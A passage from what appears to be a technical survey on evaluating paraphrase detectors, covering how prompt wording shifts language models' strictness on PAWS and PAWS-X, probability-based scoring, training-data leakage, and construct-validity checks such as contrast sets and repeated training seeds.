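The models learned from very few examples, and inference is a different task from paraphrase detection, so the exact correlations may not apply to paraphrase detectors. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't rule out that OPT and OLMo2 had seen some of the test data during pretraining. Still, the result means we can't assume that a model that does unexpectedly well on PAWS will also do unexpectedly well on other unfamiliar pairs. They recommend using several outside tests, and PARAPHRASUS provides these for paraphrases.

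## Prompted language models and the line between paraphrase and non-paraphrase

A low score on an adversarial benchmark can be as misleading as a high one. Michail and colleagues found an example when they tested Llama 3 Instruct 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on all ten PARAPHRASUS datasets. They did not fine-tune the model and varied only the prompt.

Llama had a 44.7% error rate on PAWS-X, no better than always answering "no", with the plainest prompt, which asked whether the two sentences were "paraphrases". That prompt also gave the lowest overall error of the seven set-ups. The table shows error rates in percent. One of its two middle columns is the average over the sets that contain only non-paraphrases, and the other is the average over the sets that contain only paraphrases.

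| Set-up | PAWS-X | Non-paraphrases accepted | Paraphrases rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned on PAWS | 15.2 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama, "paraphrases" | 44.7 | 9.3 | 11.8 | 20.9 |
| Llama, "semantically equivalent" | 40.7 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama, "expressing the same content" | 38.1 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 25.7 |
| "Paraphrases", with four PAWS examples | 39.0 | 2.1 | 31.6 | 24.2 |
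| "Semantically equivalent", with four PAWS examples | 34.1 | 1.0 | 41.2 | 27.5 |
| "Same content", with four PAWS examples | 33.2 | 0.8 | 48.2 | 29.6 |

Among the prompted set-ups, the best and worst performers on PAWS-X swapped places in the overall ranking.

But that ranking depends on the benchmark's averaging, which favours a lenient prompt because it gives the two small paraphrase-only sets a third of the weight. If every pair counted equally, the plain prompt would have the highest error of the six prompts, about 22%, and the prompt in the last row would have the lowest, about 14%. The fine-tuned model's error would be higher than the plain prompt's, at about 25%. So the best prompt depends on how much a missed paraphrase matters compared with a false alarm.

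### Strictness and ability in one number

A prompted model outputs only "yes" or "no", but it helps to imagine that the model scores each pair for similarity of meaning and answers "yes" above some cut-off. Here are four pairs with invented scores.

| Pair | Paraphrase? | Score | Cut-off of 50 | Cut-off of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km / 20 kilometers | Yes | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Can a bad person become good? / Can a good person become bad? | No | 70 | Yes (wrong) | No |
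| Avoid procrastination / Stop postponing what you seek to do | Yes | 60 | Yes | No (wrong) |
| Avoid procrastination / The team toured Australia in 1953 | No | 5 | No | No |

Both cut-offs get three of the four pairs right. But on a test made of the first two rows, which have similar wording, the lower cut-off gets 50% and the higher one 100%. On a test made of the first and third rows, which are both paraphrases, the results are reversed. The model's ability is the same throughout, since the scores it gives the pairs don't change. No cut-off can fix its one ranking mistake, which is placing the second pair above the third.

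Changing Llama's prompt had much the same effect as moving the cut-off. When Michail and colleagues replaced "paraphrases" with "semantically equivalent", the average false positive rate fell from 9.3% to 1.2%, while the share of paraphrases rejected rose from 11.8% to 41.0%. They had expected this wording to make the model strict. The wording "expressing the same content" was nearly as strict, although they had expected it to fall between the other two.

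### How much of the low score was strictness

Michail and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much of Llama's error on PAWS came from its cut-off. With the plain prompt, Llama answered "yes" to 79% of the PAWS training pairs, of which only 44% are paraphrases. Suppose it also answered "yes" to 79% of the English test pairs. Then, as shares of all pairs:

wrong "yes" − wrong "no" = 79 − 44 = 35

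wrong "yes" + wrong "no" = 34.75 (its error rate on the English test pairs)

So nearly all of its errors were wrong "yes" answers. The table below shows the same calculation for the other wordings. The last column is a difference that gives no advantage to a model that always gives the same answer.

| Wording | Error on English PAWS-X | "Yes" to paraphrases (estimated) | "Yes" to non-paraphrases (estimated) | Difference |
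|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paraphrases" | 34.75% | 100% | 62% | 38 |
| "Semantically equivalent" | 33.6% | 79% | 43% | 36 |
| "Expressing the same content" | 29.65% | 80% | 37% | 43 |

Switching from the first wording to the second changed the error rate by only about one point, because two changes nearly cancelled out. With the second wording, Llama rejected many more non-paraphrases but missed about a fifth of the paraphrases.

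Strictness still doesn't fully explain the low score. The fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa got 6.15% of the English pairs wrong, which corresponds to a difference of about 88, and no wording brought Llama close to that. Llama was poor at telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases among word-swap pairs. But that weakness didn't predict its performance on the datasets made only of non-paraphrases, where it had far fewer false positives than the fine-tuned model.

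The 44.7% average error also reflects Llama's command of other languages. With the plain prompt, its error ranged from 34.75% in English to 50.2% in Korean, and in Japanese, Korean and Chinese it did worse than always answering "no". The seven-language average therefore underestimates Llama's accuracy for someone who needs only English.

### Four examples from PAWS

Adding two positive and two negative PAWS pairs to the prompt lowered the PAWS-X error with every wording. With the plain wording, the overall error fell from 44.7% to 39.0%. The English error rose slightly, from 34.75% to 35.5%, so all of the gain came from the other six languages.

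The examples also made the plain prompt much stricter. False positives fell from 9.3% to 2.1%, missed paraphrases rose from 11.8% to 31.6%, and the error on MRPC rose from 23.6% to 33.2%. With the "same content" wording, the share of simple paraphrases in TRUE that Llama rejected rose from 35.3% to 50.9%.

Even a balanced set of examples makes a model stricter, possibly because the positive PAWS pairs are close to copies of each other and so suggest that a paraphrase has to be a near-copy. Michail and colleagues didn't test this, but four ordinary paraphrases with very different wording would make a good comparison. Examples that improve a benchmark score can make a detector worse at finding freely reworded text.

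### Errors that no cut-off can fix

Llama also made some errors with all three wordings. It rejected these pairs every time, although each is a paraphrase:

- The girl was saddened by the disaster. / The disaster saddened the girl.
- The boy looked up the answer. / The boy looked the answer up.
- Behavioral problems. / Problems behaving.

Yet it accepted a pair in which one sentence says that a coming threat was not from sleeper cells and the other says that sleeper cells were the only significant threat. A stricter cut-off might fix that error but not the other three, while a looser one might fix those three but not this one. These errors are failures of ability, since even a strict reader would accept the first two pairs.

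Most errors on TRUE were less consistent across prompts. In 92% of the cases where at least one prompt gave the wrong answer, at least one other gave the right one. This suggests that the model can often recognise a pair under some wording, but it doesn't help a user who has to choose one prompt in advance.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compares prompting with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal activity. In detecting rhetorical parallelism, a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.93 out of 1 when probed and 0.18 when prompted. But in matching stories with analogous plots, it scored only about 0.35 with either method, so a low prompted score sometimes reflects missing information.

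*Computation Over Geometry* (2026) uses PAWS-X pairs matched for word overlap and finds that models can detect sameness of meaning when they process both sentences in one pass, but not when their separately made embeddings are compared. The advantage persisted when made-up words were substituted, which suggests that part of the skill doesn't depend on knowing what the words mean. This would be expected if a model mainly checks whether matching words have matching roles.

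### Using the probabilities behind "yes" and "no"

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so researchers can use those probabilities instead of just its answer. ParaPLUIE, introduced in 2025, does this for paraphrase detection. The prompt asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the score compares the two possible answers:

score = log P("Yes" | prompt) − log P("No" | prompt)

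If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the score is log(0.9/0.1) = log 9 ≈ 2.2. A pair that scores above 0 counts as a paraphrase. Because this cut-off is explicit, anyone can move it without rewording the prompt.

Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *-PLUIE*, tested the method on French sentences in which people had replaced words either with synonyms or with paronyms, words that look or sound similar but mean something else. As in PAWS, the wording stays close whether or not the meaning changes. About a third of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" is right 66% of the time. These are the results for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, with the original English prompt:

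| Method | Accuracy | Paraphrases accepted | Non-paraphrases accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yes-or-no answer | 74% | 50% | 14% |
| ParaPLUIE, cut-off of 0 | 75% | 49% | 13% |
| ParaPLUIE, cut-off of −7.47 | 73% | 73% | 28% |

Lemesle and colleagues describe the difference between the default and tuned cut-offs as minimal. That is true of accuracy, which changes by two points, but the tuned cut-off accepts nearly 50% more paraphrases and about twice as many non-paraphrases. They also tuned it on the test pairs, so it would probably do a little worse on new pairs.

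ParaPLUIE's main benefit over ordinary prompting was speed. It took 3.5 minutes to score the French pairs with Phi-4, while generating and parsing answers took 23 minutes. *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (2025) recommends it as a less compute-intensive way to check that a revised text keeps its meaning.

Older similarity measures scored far lower, with an accuracy of about 33%. They couldn't separate paraphrases from non-paraphrases on this test, but the figure makes them look worse than they were because Lemesle and colleagues set each measure's cut-off to maximise F1. When a measure can't separate the pairs, the best F1 comes from labelling every pair a paraphrase. Maximising accuracy instead would have given at least 66%, from labelling every pair a non-paraphrase.

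Another way to avoid choosing a cut-off is to evaluate a measure at all of them. Arumugam and colleagues report the best F1 over all cut-offs and the AUROC for datasets including MRPC and PAWS-Wiki. Half the pairs in their datasets are paraphrases, so even a measure that can't tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases gets a best F1 of at least 67%, which makes the AUROC easier to interpret.

### Two models with the same F1

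Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) compared paraphrase detection methods in *SPARTA* because they needed a reliable detector. They were rewording requests to image models, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", to find versions that made the models fail. A failure counts only if the new request means the same as the original.

They labelled 310 pairs by hand and tried Michail and colleagues' plain prompt on two models, Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 called Nemotron. They also tried a detailed prompt with instructions, ten examples and a five-point scale on which only a 5 counted as "yes". They then added two filters. One rejected changes in capital letters or final punctuation, and the other rejected pairs whose embeddings were too far apart.

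The published recall figures fit a total of 111 valid paraphrases, which makes it possible to calculate the false positive rates and accuracies below.

| Model and method | Valid paraphrases accepted | Invalid ones accepted | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, plain prompt | 96% | 58% | 64.1 | 61% |
| Nemotron, plain prompt | 64% | 21% | 63.7 | 74% |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt | 95% | 47% | 68.0 | 68% |
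| Nemotron, detailed prompt | 71% | 32% | 62.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt and filters | 85% | 23% | 74.9 | 80% |
| Nemotron, plain prompt and filters | 60% | 9% | 68.7 | 80% |

With the plain prompt, the two models had almost the same F1, but Qwen3 accepted more than half of the invalid paraphrases, while Nemotron accepted about a fifth. Models can therefore differ in strictness even when given the same prompt. The detailed prompt made Qwen3 stricter and Nemotron more lenient, so a prompt tuned on one model may not suit another.

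Zinkovich and colleagues chose the fifth set-up because it had the highest F1. The last set-up was just as accurate and might have suited their purpose better, since an invalid paraphrase that is accepted as valid is wrongly counted as a failure of the image model.

Part of the improvement from the filters comes from a rule about formatting rather than meaning. In the human labels, a pair counts as invalid if the capitals or final punctuation change, and one of the filters enforces the same rule. Qwen3's errors with the plain prompt therefore include pairs that most people would call paraphrases. More seriously, both models tended to accept vague, riddle-like rewordings, such as one that replaced "the sauce" with a long description of something neither main ingredient nor garnish.

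### Choosing the better of two sentences

If a prompt changed only how strict a model is, the prompt should have no effect when the model just has to pick the better of two candidates. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* Each of its 119 English items has a source sentence, a good paraphrase, and a bad one that adds or contradicts something, for example by changing a number or inserting a negation.

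The prompt's wording still mattered a great deal for the small model. Across six prompts, Llama 3 8B's F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.87. It scored 0.87 when asked which candidate supports the source, but only 0.37 when asked which one contradicts it. A model that can answer one question should be able to answer the other by elimination, so it probably had more trouble with the instruction than with the sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version's F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.94.

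A much smaller model trained to recognise entailment scored 0.90, with no prompt to tune. It had an advantage because the test defines a bad paraphrase as one that doesn't follow from the source. A candidate that only leaves something out counts as good, so in that respect the test is easier than detecting true paraphrases.

Given these results, a low prompted score is hard to interpret on its own. It may come from a misplaced cut-off, a misunderstood instruction or a failure to compare meanings. Trying several prompts is an easy way to start telling these causes apart.

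### Scores of newer models

Most of these figures come from small and medium-sized open models. A search for PAWS or PAWS-X scores from the leading models of late 2026 found none, though some may exist. GPT-4, which averaged 73.0% on PAWS-X, is several generations old, so its score doesn't establish a limit on what current models can do.

The test is easy to run. Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests hosted by the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the PAWS pairs of Zhang and colleagues with a yes-or-no prompt. Its maintainers updated it in February 2026, and its documentation lists no model scores. The test reports only accuracy, so a result would mix strictness with ability, as described above.

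In the documentation's example, one sentence says that some areas "correspond" to traditional districts of Scotland, and the other says that they "roughly correspond". The pair is labeled "yes", but even a very capable model could reasonably answer "no" if it treated "roughly" as a difference in meaning, and that answer would be marked wrong.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) provides some evidence on how much a model's size affects this kind of judgment. It compares two Qwen3 models as judges of whether two answers, such as "The early Polish state" and "Poland", are equivalent. The 4-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter models differed in accuracy by only 1.4% on average. The smaller model was usually stricter and rejected more of the less obvious rewordings. Short answers to a known question are probably easier to compare than PAWS sentences, though, so the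 gap could be larger on PAWS.

It is therefore unclear whether the strongest models still do worse on adversarial pairs than on ordinary ones. Llama 3 8B did, with error rates of 34.75% on English PAWS-X pairs and 12.9% on dissimilar STS pairs. To check a current model, one would need to run it on both kinds of pair with the same prompts and report the two kinds of error separately.

### When the test pairs are in the training data

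A high score from a prompted model raises a further problem. PAWS has been public since 2019, labels included, so a model trained on text from the web may have seen the answers. If it remembers the labels for a share m of the test pairs and gets a share a of the rest right, then:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that has memorised half the labels and gets 70% of the rest right scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. The score alone can't distinguish it from a model that has memorised nothing and gets 85% of all the labels right.

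Leakage of the training pairs is a subtler problem. If a developer includes them among the many tasks used to teach a model to follow instructions, the model hasn't seen the test answers, but it has learned from pairs made in the same way. Its score should therefore be treated like that of a fine-tuned model.

Having learned the Wikipedia facts behind the sentences can also help a model, as it might have helped BERT. A model that has learned that David Godwin represents Emma Townshend can spot the false version without having seen the pair, but such facts wouldn't help it with two sentences about people who weren't in its training data.

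Leakage explains high scores much better than low ones. Llama 3 8B may have seen PAWS-X pairs in training, but it can't have benefited much, because its error rate is near what it would get by giving the same answer for every pair.

For many tests, researchers can check for memorisation by rewording the items. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) rewords 599 multiple-choice science questions and leaves the answer options unchanged. A model that relied on having seen the exact question should do worse on the new version. This method is harder to apply to PAWS because rewording one of the sentences can change whether the pair is a paraphrase, so people would have to judge the pairs again.

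Replacing the names would be safer. If two invented names replace "Emma Townshend" and "David Godwin" in both sentences, the label stays the same, but the model can no longer rely on the exact text or on information about the real people from its training data. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that it had been relying on one or the other. Pairs made from articles published after the model's training ended would be a stronger check, but people would have to label them.

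## How to check whether a paraphrase benchmark measures the general ability

Replacing names in the test pairs can expose memorised answers, but a benchmark that no model has seen before can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Their term for how well a test measures the trait or ability people use it to measure is construct validity.

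### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect test results to reflect. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle may care only whether the score predicts good work, which later performance will show, and so needs no construct. Construct validity matters when no outside criterion and no list of possible test items is good enough to define the attribute. This is true of paraphrase detection, because definitions of a paraphrase differ between datasets and nobody can list every kind of sentence pair.

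In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with another anxiety scale supports the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims count against ambition.

Evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test, so the same test can be valid under one interpretation and not under another. Cronbach and Meehl describe checking whether groups that should differ on a test do, as when churchgoers and other people get different scores on a scale of attitudes to the church. Zhang and colleagues similarly compared models that represent word order with models that don't. The scores differed as expected, which supports interpreting PAWS as a test of sensitivity to word order.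 Their paper has no comparable evidence for interpreting it as a test of paraphrase detection in general.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapted these ideas for computer science. It separates validity from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. The paper also treats validity as a matter of degree, so it is useful to ask how well PAWS scores measure the general ability.

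Benchmark makers often don't address whether their benchmark measures the general ability. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The sample doesn't include PAWS, which was published before the years the review covered for its conference.

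Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people read its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. PAWS scores are good evidence of a narrow skill, but much the same problem arises when people describe them in broader terms.

### Coverage, agreement, separation and prediction

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, of which four are especially useful for paraphrase benchmarks.

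Content validity is whether a test covers everything that matters about the construct. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of measuring social and economic status by income, which leaves out wealth, education and occupation. Nighojkar and Licato note that PAWS doesn't explicitly test what each sentence implies. PAWS also leaves out hard positives, easy negatives and most kinds of rewording, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not fill any of these gaps.

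Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. If PAWS and QQP both measured a general ability, models that score higher on one should usually score higher on the other. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on PAWS, RoBERTa scored higher than the positive-only model on PAWS but lower on all three outside datasets.

That disagreement alone doesn't show that PAWS is the faulty test. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests fail to correlate as expected, either test or the construct itself may be at fault. MRPC's loose labels could lower its agreement with any strict test. "Paraphrase detection" may also be several skills with one name, in which case no single score could measure it well.

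Agreement between benchmarks can also be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach warn that a match with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. PAWS-QQP and PAWS-Wiki agree to some extent, but the same team made both with the same swapping program, so they could share the same faults. Agreement between tests made by different methods is much better evidence that they measure the general ability.

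*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends checking such patterns with a latent factor model. In its simplest standard form, the score of model i on test j is:

score(i, j) = average(j) + weight(j) × ability(i) + remainder(i, j)

The method estimates each model's ability as a number, and a test's weight is how strongly its scores depend on that ability. It would support a general skill if PAWS, QQP and STS all had large weights for one shared ability, and count against one if a separate ability were needed to explain the PAWS scores. But the method needs scores from many different models, and PARAPHRASUS reports only seven set-ups, six of which use the same Llama model with different prompts.

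A benchmark has discriminant validity if it measures the intended ability separately from others. A PAWS score shouldn't depend heavily on how many Wikipedia facts a model knows, and a PAWS-X score shouldn't depend on how well it reads Korean. The second condition clearly fails for Llama 3 8B, whose error rate was about 15 points higher in Korean than in English. Bean and colleagues suggest testing these other skills separately and adjusting the scores. For PAWS-X, a simple version would test whether the model understands each sentence before asking it to compare two.

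A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test that is related to the construct. For a paraphrase detector, this could be its success at finding duplicate questions on a real forum. QQP is close to that task, and RoBERTa's drop from 93.6% on PAWS to 63.6% on Quora questions suggests that PAWS scores may predict such success poorly.

Ordinary similarity tests have a related problem. *Just Rank* (2022) cites earlier findings that scores on them have little or even negative correlation with scores on the tasks people use sentence embeddings for. Some of those tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, don't require recognising paraphrases, so this is weak evidence about paraphrase tests. Someone who needs a detector for only one purpose doesn't need to know whether a benchmark measures the general ability. They can label a few hundred pairs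 from that purpose instead, as Zinkovich and colleagues did with requests to image models.

### Five practical checks

These aspects are hard to measure directly, but researchers have cheaper checks that each look for a particular fault.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Done on PAWS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial baselines | A score that a very simple rule would match | Any subtler shortcut | Partly, in the original paper |
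| Models shown one sentence of the pair | Clues to the label inside a single sentence | Clues spread over both sentences | Not in the original paper |
| Contrast sets | Failures on small edits that change the label | Failures on kinds of edit outside the set | No, but PAWS-QQP resembles one for QQP |
| Repeated training seeds | Results that depend on luck | Faults that every run shares | By several later teams |
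| Separate false positive and false negative rates | Strictness mistaken for ability | Shortcuts and gaps in coverage | By later teams, mainly on PAWS-QQP |

The bag-of-words model's failure on PAWS-Wiki rules out simple word counting, but a model might still score well by recognising how each pair was made. Before filtering and recombination, such a model would predict about 90% of the raters' labels.

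### Hiding one sentence

A model given only one sentence of each pair can't compare meanings, so if it still predicts the labels well, the individual sentences must contain clues to the labels. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that a model given only the second sentence of each SNLI pair got 70.1% right, while guessing among the three labels would get about 33%.

A dataset can score low on this check and still contain shortcuts. Adding one word from the first sentence raised the SNLI score to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. In an artificial dataset from the same paper, each sentence contains a code word. The two code words together reveal the label, but neither does alone, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use them.

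The check would probably understate a shortcut in PAWS, because Zhang and colleagues randomised the order of the sentences within each pair. Suppose every negative pair contains one swapped sentence, no positive pair does, and a model identifies swapped sentences perfectly. If the model is given one sentence from each pair at random, it gets the swapped one in half of the negative pairs. It correctly answers "no" to those, which are 28% of all pairs, and "yes" to the 44% that are paraphrases. Its accuracy is 72%, compared with 56% for always answering "no". Given both sentences, the same model would get every pair right without comparing them.

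So if a one-sentence model scored even 65% on PAWS, that would be a reason to doubt much higher scores from ordinary models. A better check would have a model rate each sentence separately for signs of editing, then combine the two ratings. If the combined ratings did well on PAWS, they would cast serious doubt on premise 3 for that benchmark.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that experts make small changes to existing test items, usually changes that reverse the right answer. For example, a true statement about two dogs in a photograph becomes a false one about three dogs. The original and its edited versions form a group, and a model is consistent on that group only if it gets every item right:

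consistency = groups with every answer right / all groups

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them a paraphrase dataset. These are three of the results, in percent.

| Dataset | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (positive or negative film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
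| NLVR2 (statements about two photographs) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

People did about equally well on the original and edited film reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so those edits had not simply made the task harder. Many of the datasets took only about a week of one person's work for roughly 1,000 edited items.

PAWS-QQP is much like a contrast set for QQP, since it contains Quora questions with small changes that often reverse the label. But a program made nearly all the changes, and they are all of one type, while Gardner and colleagues want experts to list the phenomena that matter in a dataset and make edits for each. They also keep contrast sets out of the training data, because a model could otherwise learn new simple rules from them. PAWS-QQP therefore works as a contrast set for a model trained only on QQP, but largely stops working as one once a model trains on PAWS.

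Anyone could calculate a similar consistency score for PAWS-Wiki without new labels by grouping the pairs that come from the same source sentence. Many pairs do, and Zhang and colleagues kept each source sentence within one split. If a model gets 90% of pairs right and its errors are independent, it will get all the pairs in a group of three right about 73% of the time (0.9³). A much lower figure would suggest that the model often gives pairs in the same group the same answer when their labels differ.

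Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every sentence near the original. They add that ordinary and adversarial test sets have the same limitation. This is the main reason a low PAWS score is easier to interpret than a high one.

### Repeating the training

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and training again with another seed can give a different model. This variation is a form of random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) connects random errors with reliability and systematic errors with validity.

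McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of inference pairs. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development pairs. The researchers then tested the models on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

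These are very close to the word swaps in PAWS, so a single run could badly mislead us about how a model trained on ordinary pairs handles those swaps. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) extends the approach to paraphrase models that differ only in their seed. It uses diagnostic sets to separate runs that rely on simple heuristics from those that generalise, which ordinary test scores often can't do.

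On ordinary tests, the effect of the random seed depends on the dataset and model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 0.07 for accuracy on QQP over five seeds, a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the variance was 18.22, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates that the standard deviation of underlying accuracy on MRPC between runs is 2.08 points for BERT-large and 0.21 for BERT-base.

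Zhang and colleagues report one score per model, with no spread. Their QQP-trained BERT got 33.5% on the 677 pairs of PAWS-QQP. Other teams repeated the test: Tu and colleagues got 36.1%, and *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports 32.2%. The highest and lowest scores differ by about 26 pairs. All three results support the original finding that BERT fails on these pairs, but a difference of three or four points between two models on this set means little unless each was trained several times.

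Repeating the training can't reveal a shortcut that every run learns. If the way PAWS was built left clues in the sentences, 100 models could all learn to use them and get nearly the same high score.

### Reporting the two kinds of error

Utama et al. and Bandel et al. scored paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately on PAWS-QQP, which showed that some apparent progress came from models answering "no" more often. Zhang et al. report only accuracy and the area under the precision-recall curve.

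A model that accepts no false paraphrases but misses 23% of the true ones would score 90% accuracy on PAWS-Wiki. So would a model that finds every true paraphrase but accepts 18% of the false ones. Someone who deletes duplicate texts automatically would much prefer the first model, while someone who shows possible duplicates to a human reviewer might prefer the second.

Calculating separate error rates for paraphrases and non-paraphrases is the easiest of these checks because it requires no new data or training. But the rates cover only the pairs in the test, so a model could have low rates of both errors on PAWS and still label unrelated sentences as paraphrases in other data.

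### The dispute over adversarial construction

Building a test to be hard may also make it less valid. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) sets out four requirements for a benchmark. Good performance should imply robust ability at the task in the relevant kind of text, the labels should be accurate and unambiguous, the test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter, and it should discourage harmful social biases.

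They say that if a benchmark fully meets the first requirement, a clear improvement on it should carry over to any other valid test of the same task in the same kind of text. This is close to the conclusion drawn from PAWS scores, but it covers only one kind of text. A benchmark made from Wikipedia sentences could meet the requirement without predicting performance on Twitter posts. But most of the gaps in PAWS are missing kinds of sentence pair, and a wider choice of pairs from Wikipedia would expose many of the same failures.

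Bowman and Dahl accept much of the case for harder tests. Many models had reached human-level scores on popular benchmarks while still failing simple examples. Hard tests can also be smaller. By their estimate, a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

They object to adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that some existing model gets wrong. They argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. It can remove whole skills from the test because the chosen model already has them, and it can reward other models for being different from that model without being better.

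Suppose model A fails on questions 1 to 10 out of 100, and model B fails on questions 11 to 20. They are equally good, but on a test made only of the questions A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 100%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how serious this is. They filtered two inference datasets and two multiple-choice datasets with each of 18 models in turn. The filtering model, or adversary, converted the items into lists of numbers. The researchers then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data in this form and removed the test items that the classifiers usually got right.

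The filtered tests were much harder. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. A model usually dropped several places, and never rose, when it and the adversary came from the same pretrained network. Stronger adversaries also left more items on which human annotators had disagreed.

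Phang and colleagues caution that some of the changes in the models' ranking are to be expected when every model scores close to chance, because a few items can then change the order. They advise against using the adversary to judge how hard the test is, but they don't reject adversarial tests.

Most of these objections don't apply to PAWS. Zhang and colleagues generated its pairs by rule and didn't select them by whether BERT or any other paraphrase model got them wrong, so no model starts with the disadvantage that Phang and colleagues measured. The language model in the swapping procedure only checked sentences for fluency, which could at most disadvantage a detector that relied on fluency. PAWS also dropped the pairs its raters disagreed on, so pairs with disputed labels are underrepresented rather than overrepresented.

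Nighojkar and Licato's adversarial task is more likely to put some detectors at an unfair disadvantage, because its payments depended on BLEURT scores. A detector built on BLEURT would probably do worse on it than an equally good detector built on something else.

The objection about coverage also applies to PAWS, but for a different reason. Adversarial filtering removes coverage of skills that one model already has, while PAWS leaves out other kinds of pair because it was designed to test one phenomenon. Bowman and Dahl similarly consider expert-written examples useful for diagnosing a specific failure but a poor basis for a broad benchmark, because they tend to concentrate on what researchers already study. PAWS seems best understood the same way, as a diagnostic test that is fair to different models but not broad.

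### Whether success on one outside test predicts success on another

Boglioni and colleagues studied inference between sentences and found that good results on one unfamiliar test didn't consistently go with good results on others. Their seven unfamiliar tests were PAWS, WNLI, SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI and whichever of SNLI and MNLI the model hadn't trained on.

The partial correlations compare residuals, the amounts by which a model scored above or below the score predicted from its training task. These invented scores show how much a partial correlation can differ from an ordinary one.

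| Point in training | PAWS: predicted | PAWS: actual | Residual | Other test: predicted | Other test: actual | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 51 | +1 | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| Middle | 55 | 53 | −2 | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Late | 60 | 61 | +1 | 80 | 79 | −1 |

Both scores rise throughout, and their ordinary correlation is about 0.88. But whenever the model does better than expected on PAWS, it does worse than expected on the other test, so the partial correlation is −1.

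In the real results, training on MNLI instead of SNLI didn't reliably strengthen the correlations. For each outside test, at least one model did well, but every model did poorly on at least one test.

After fine-tuning on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS. Someone who had tested it only on MNLI would have thought that it generalised well. The PAWS score varied by about 4 points over three runs, far too little to explain the gap.

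Part of the gap may come from how the experiment used PAWS. Boglioni and colleagues removed the neutral pairs from the inference data, so the models learned to tell whether two sentences follow from each other or contradict each other, but had no training examples of pairs that do neither. Many word swaps produce such pairs. If Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder, it doesn't follow that Tom looks over Jerry's, but both could happen.

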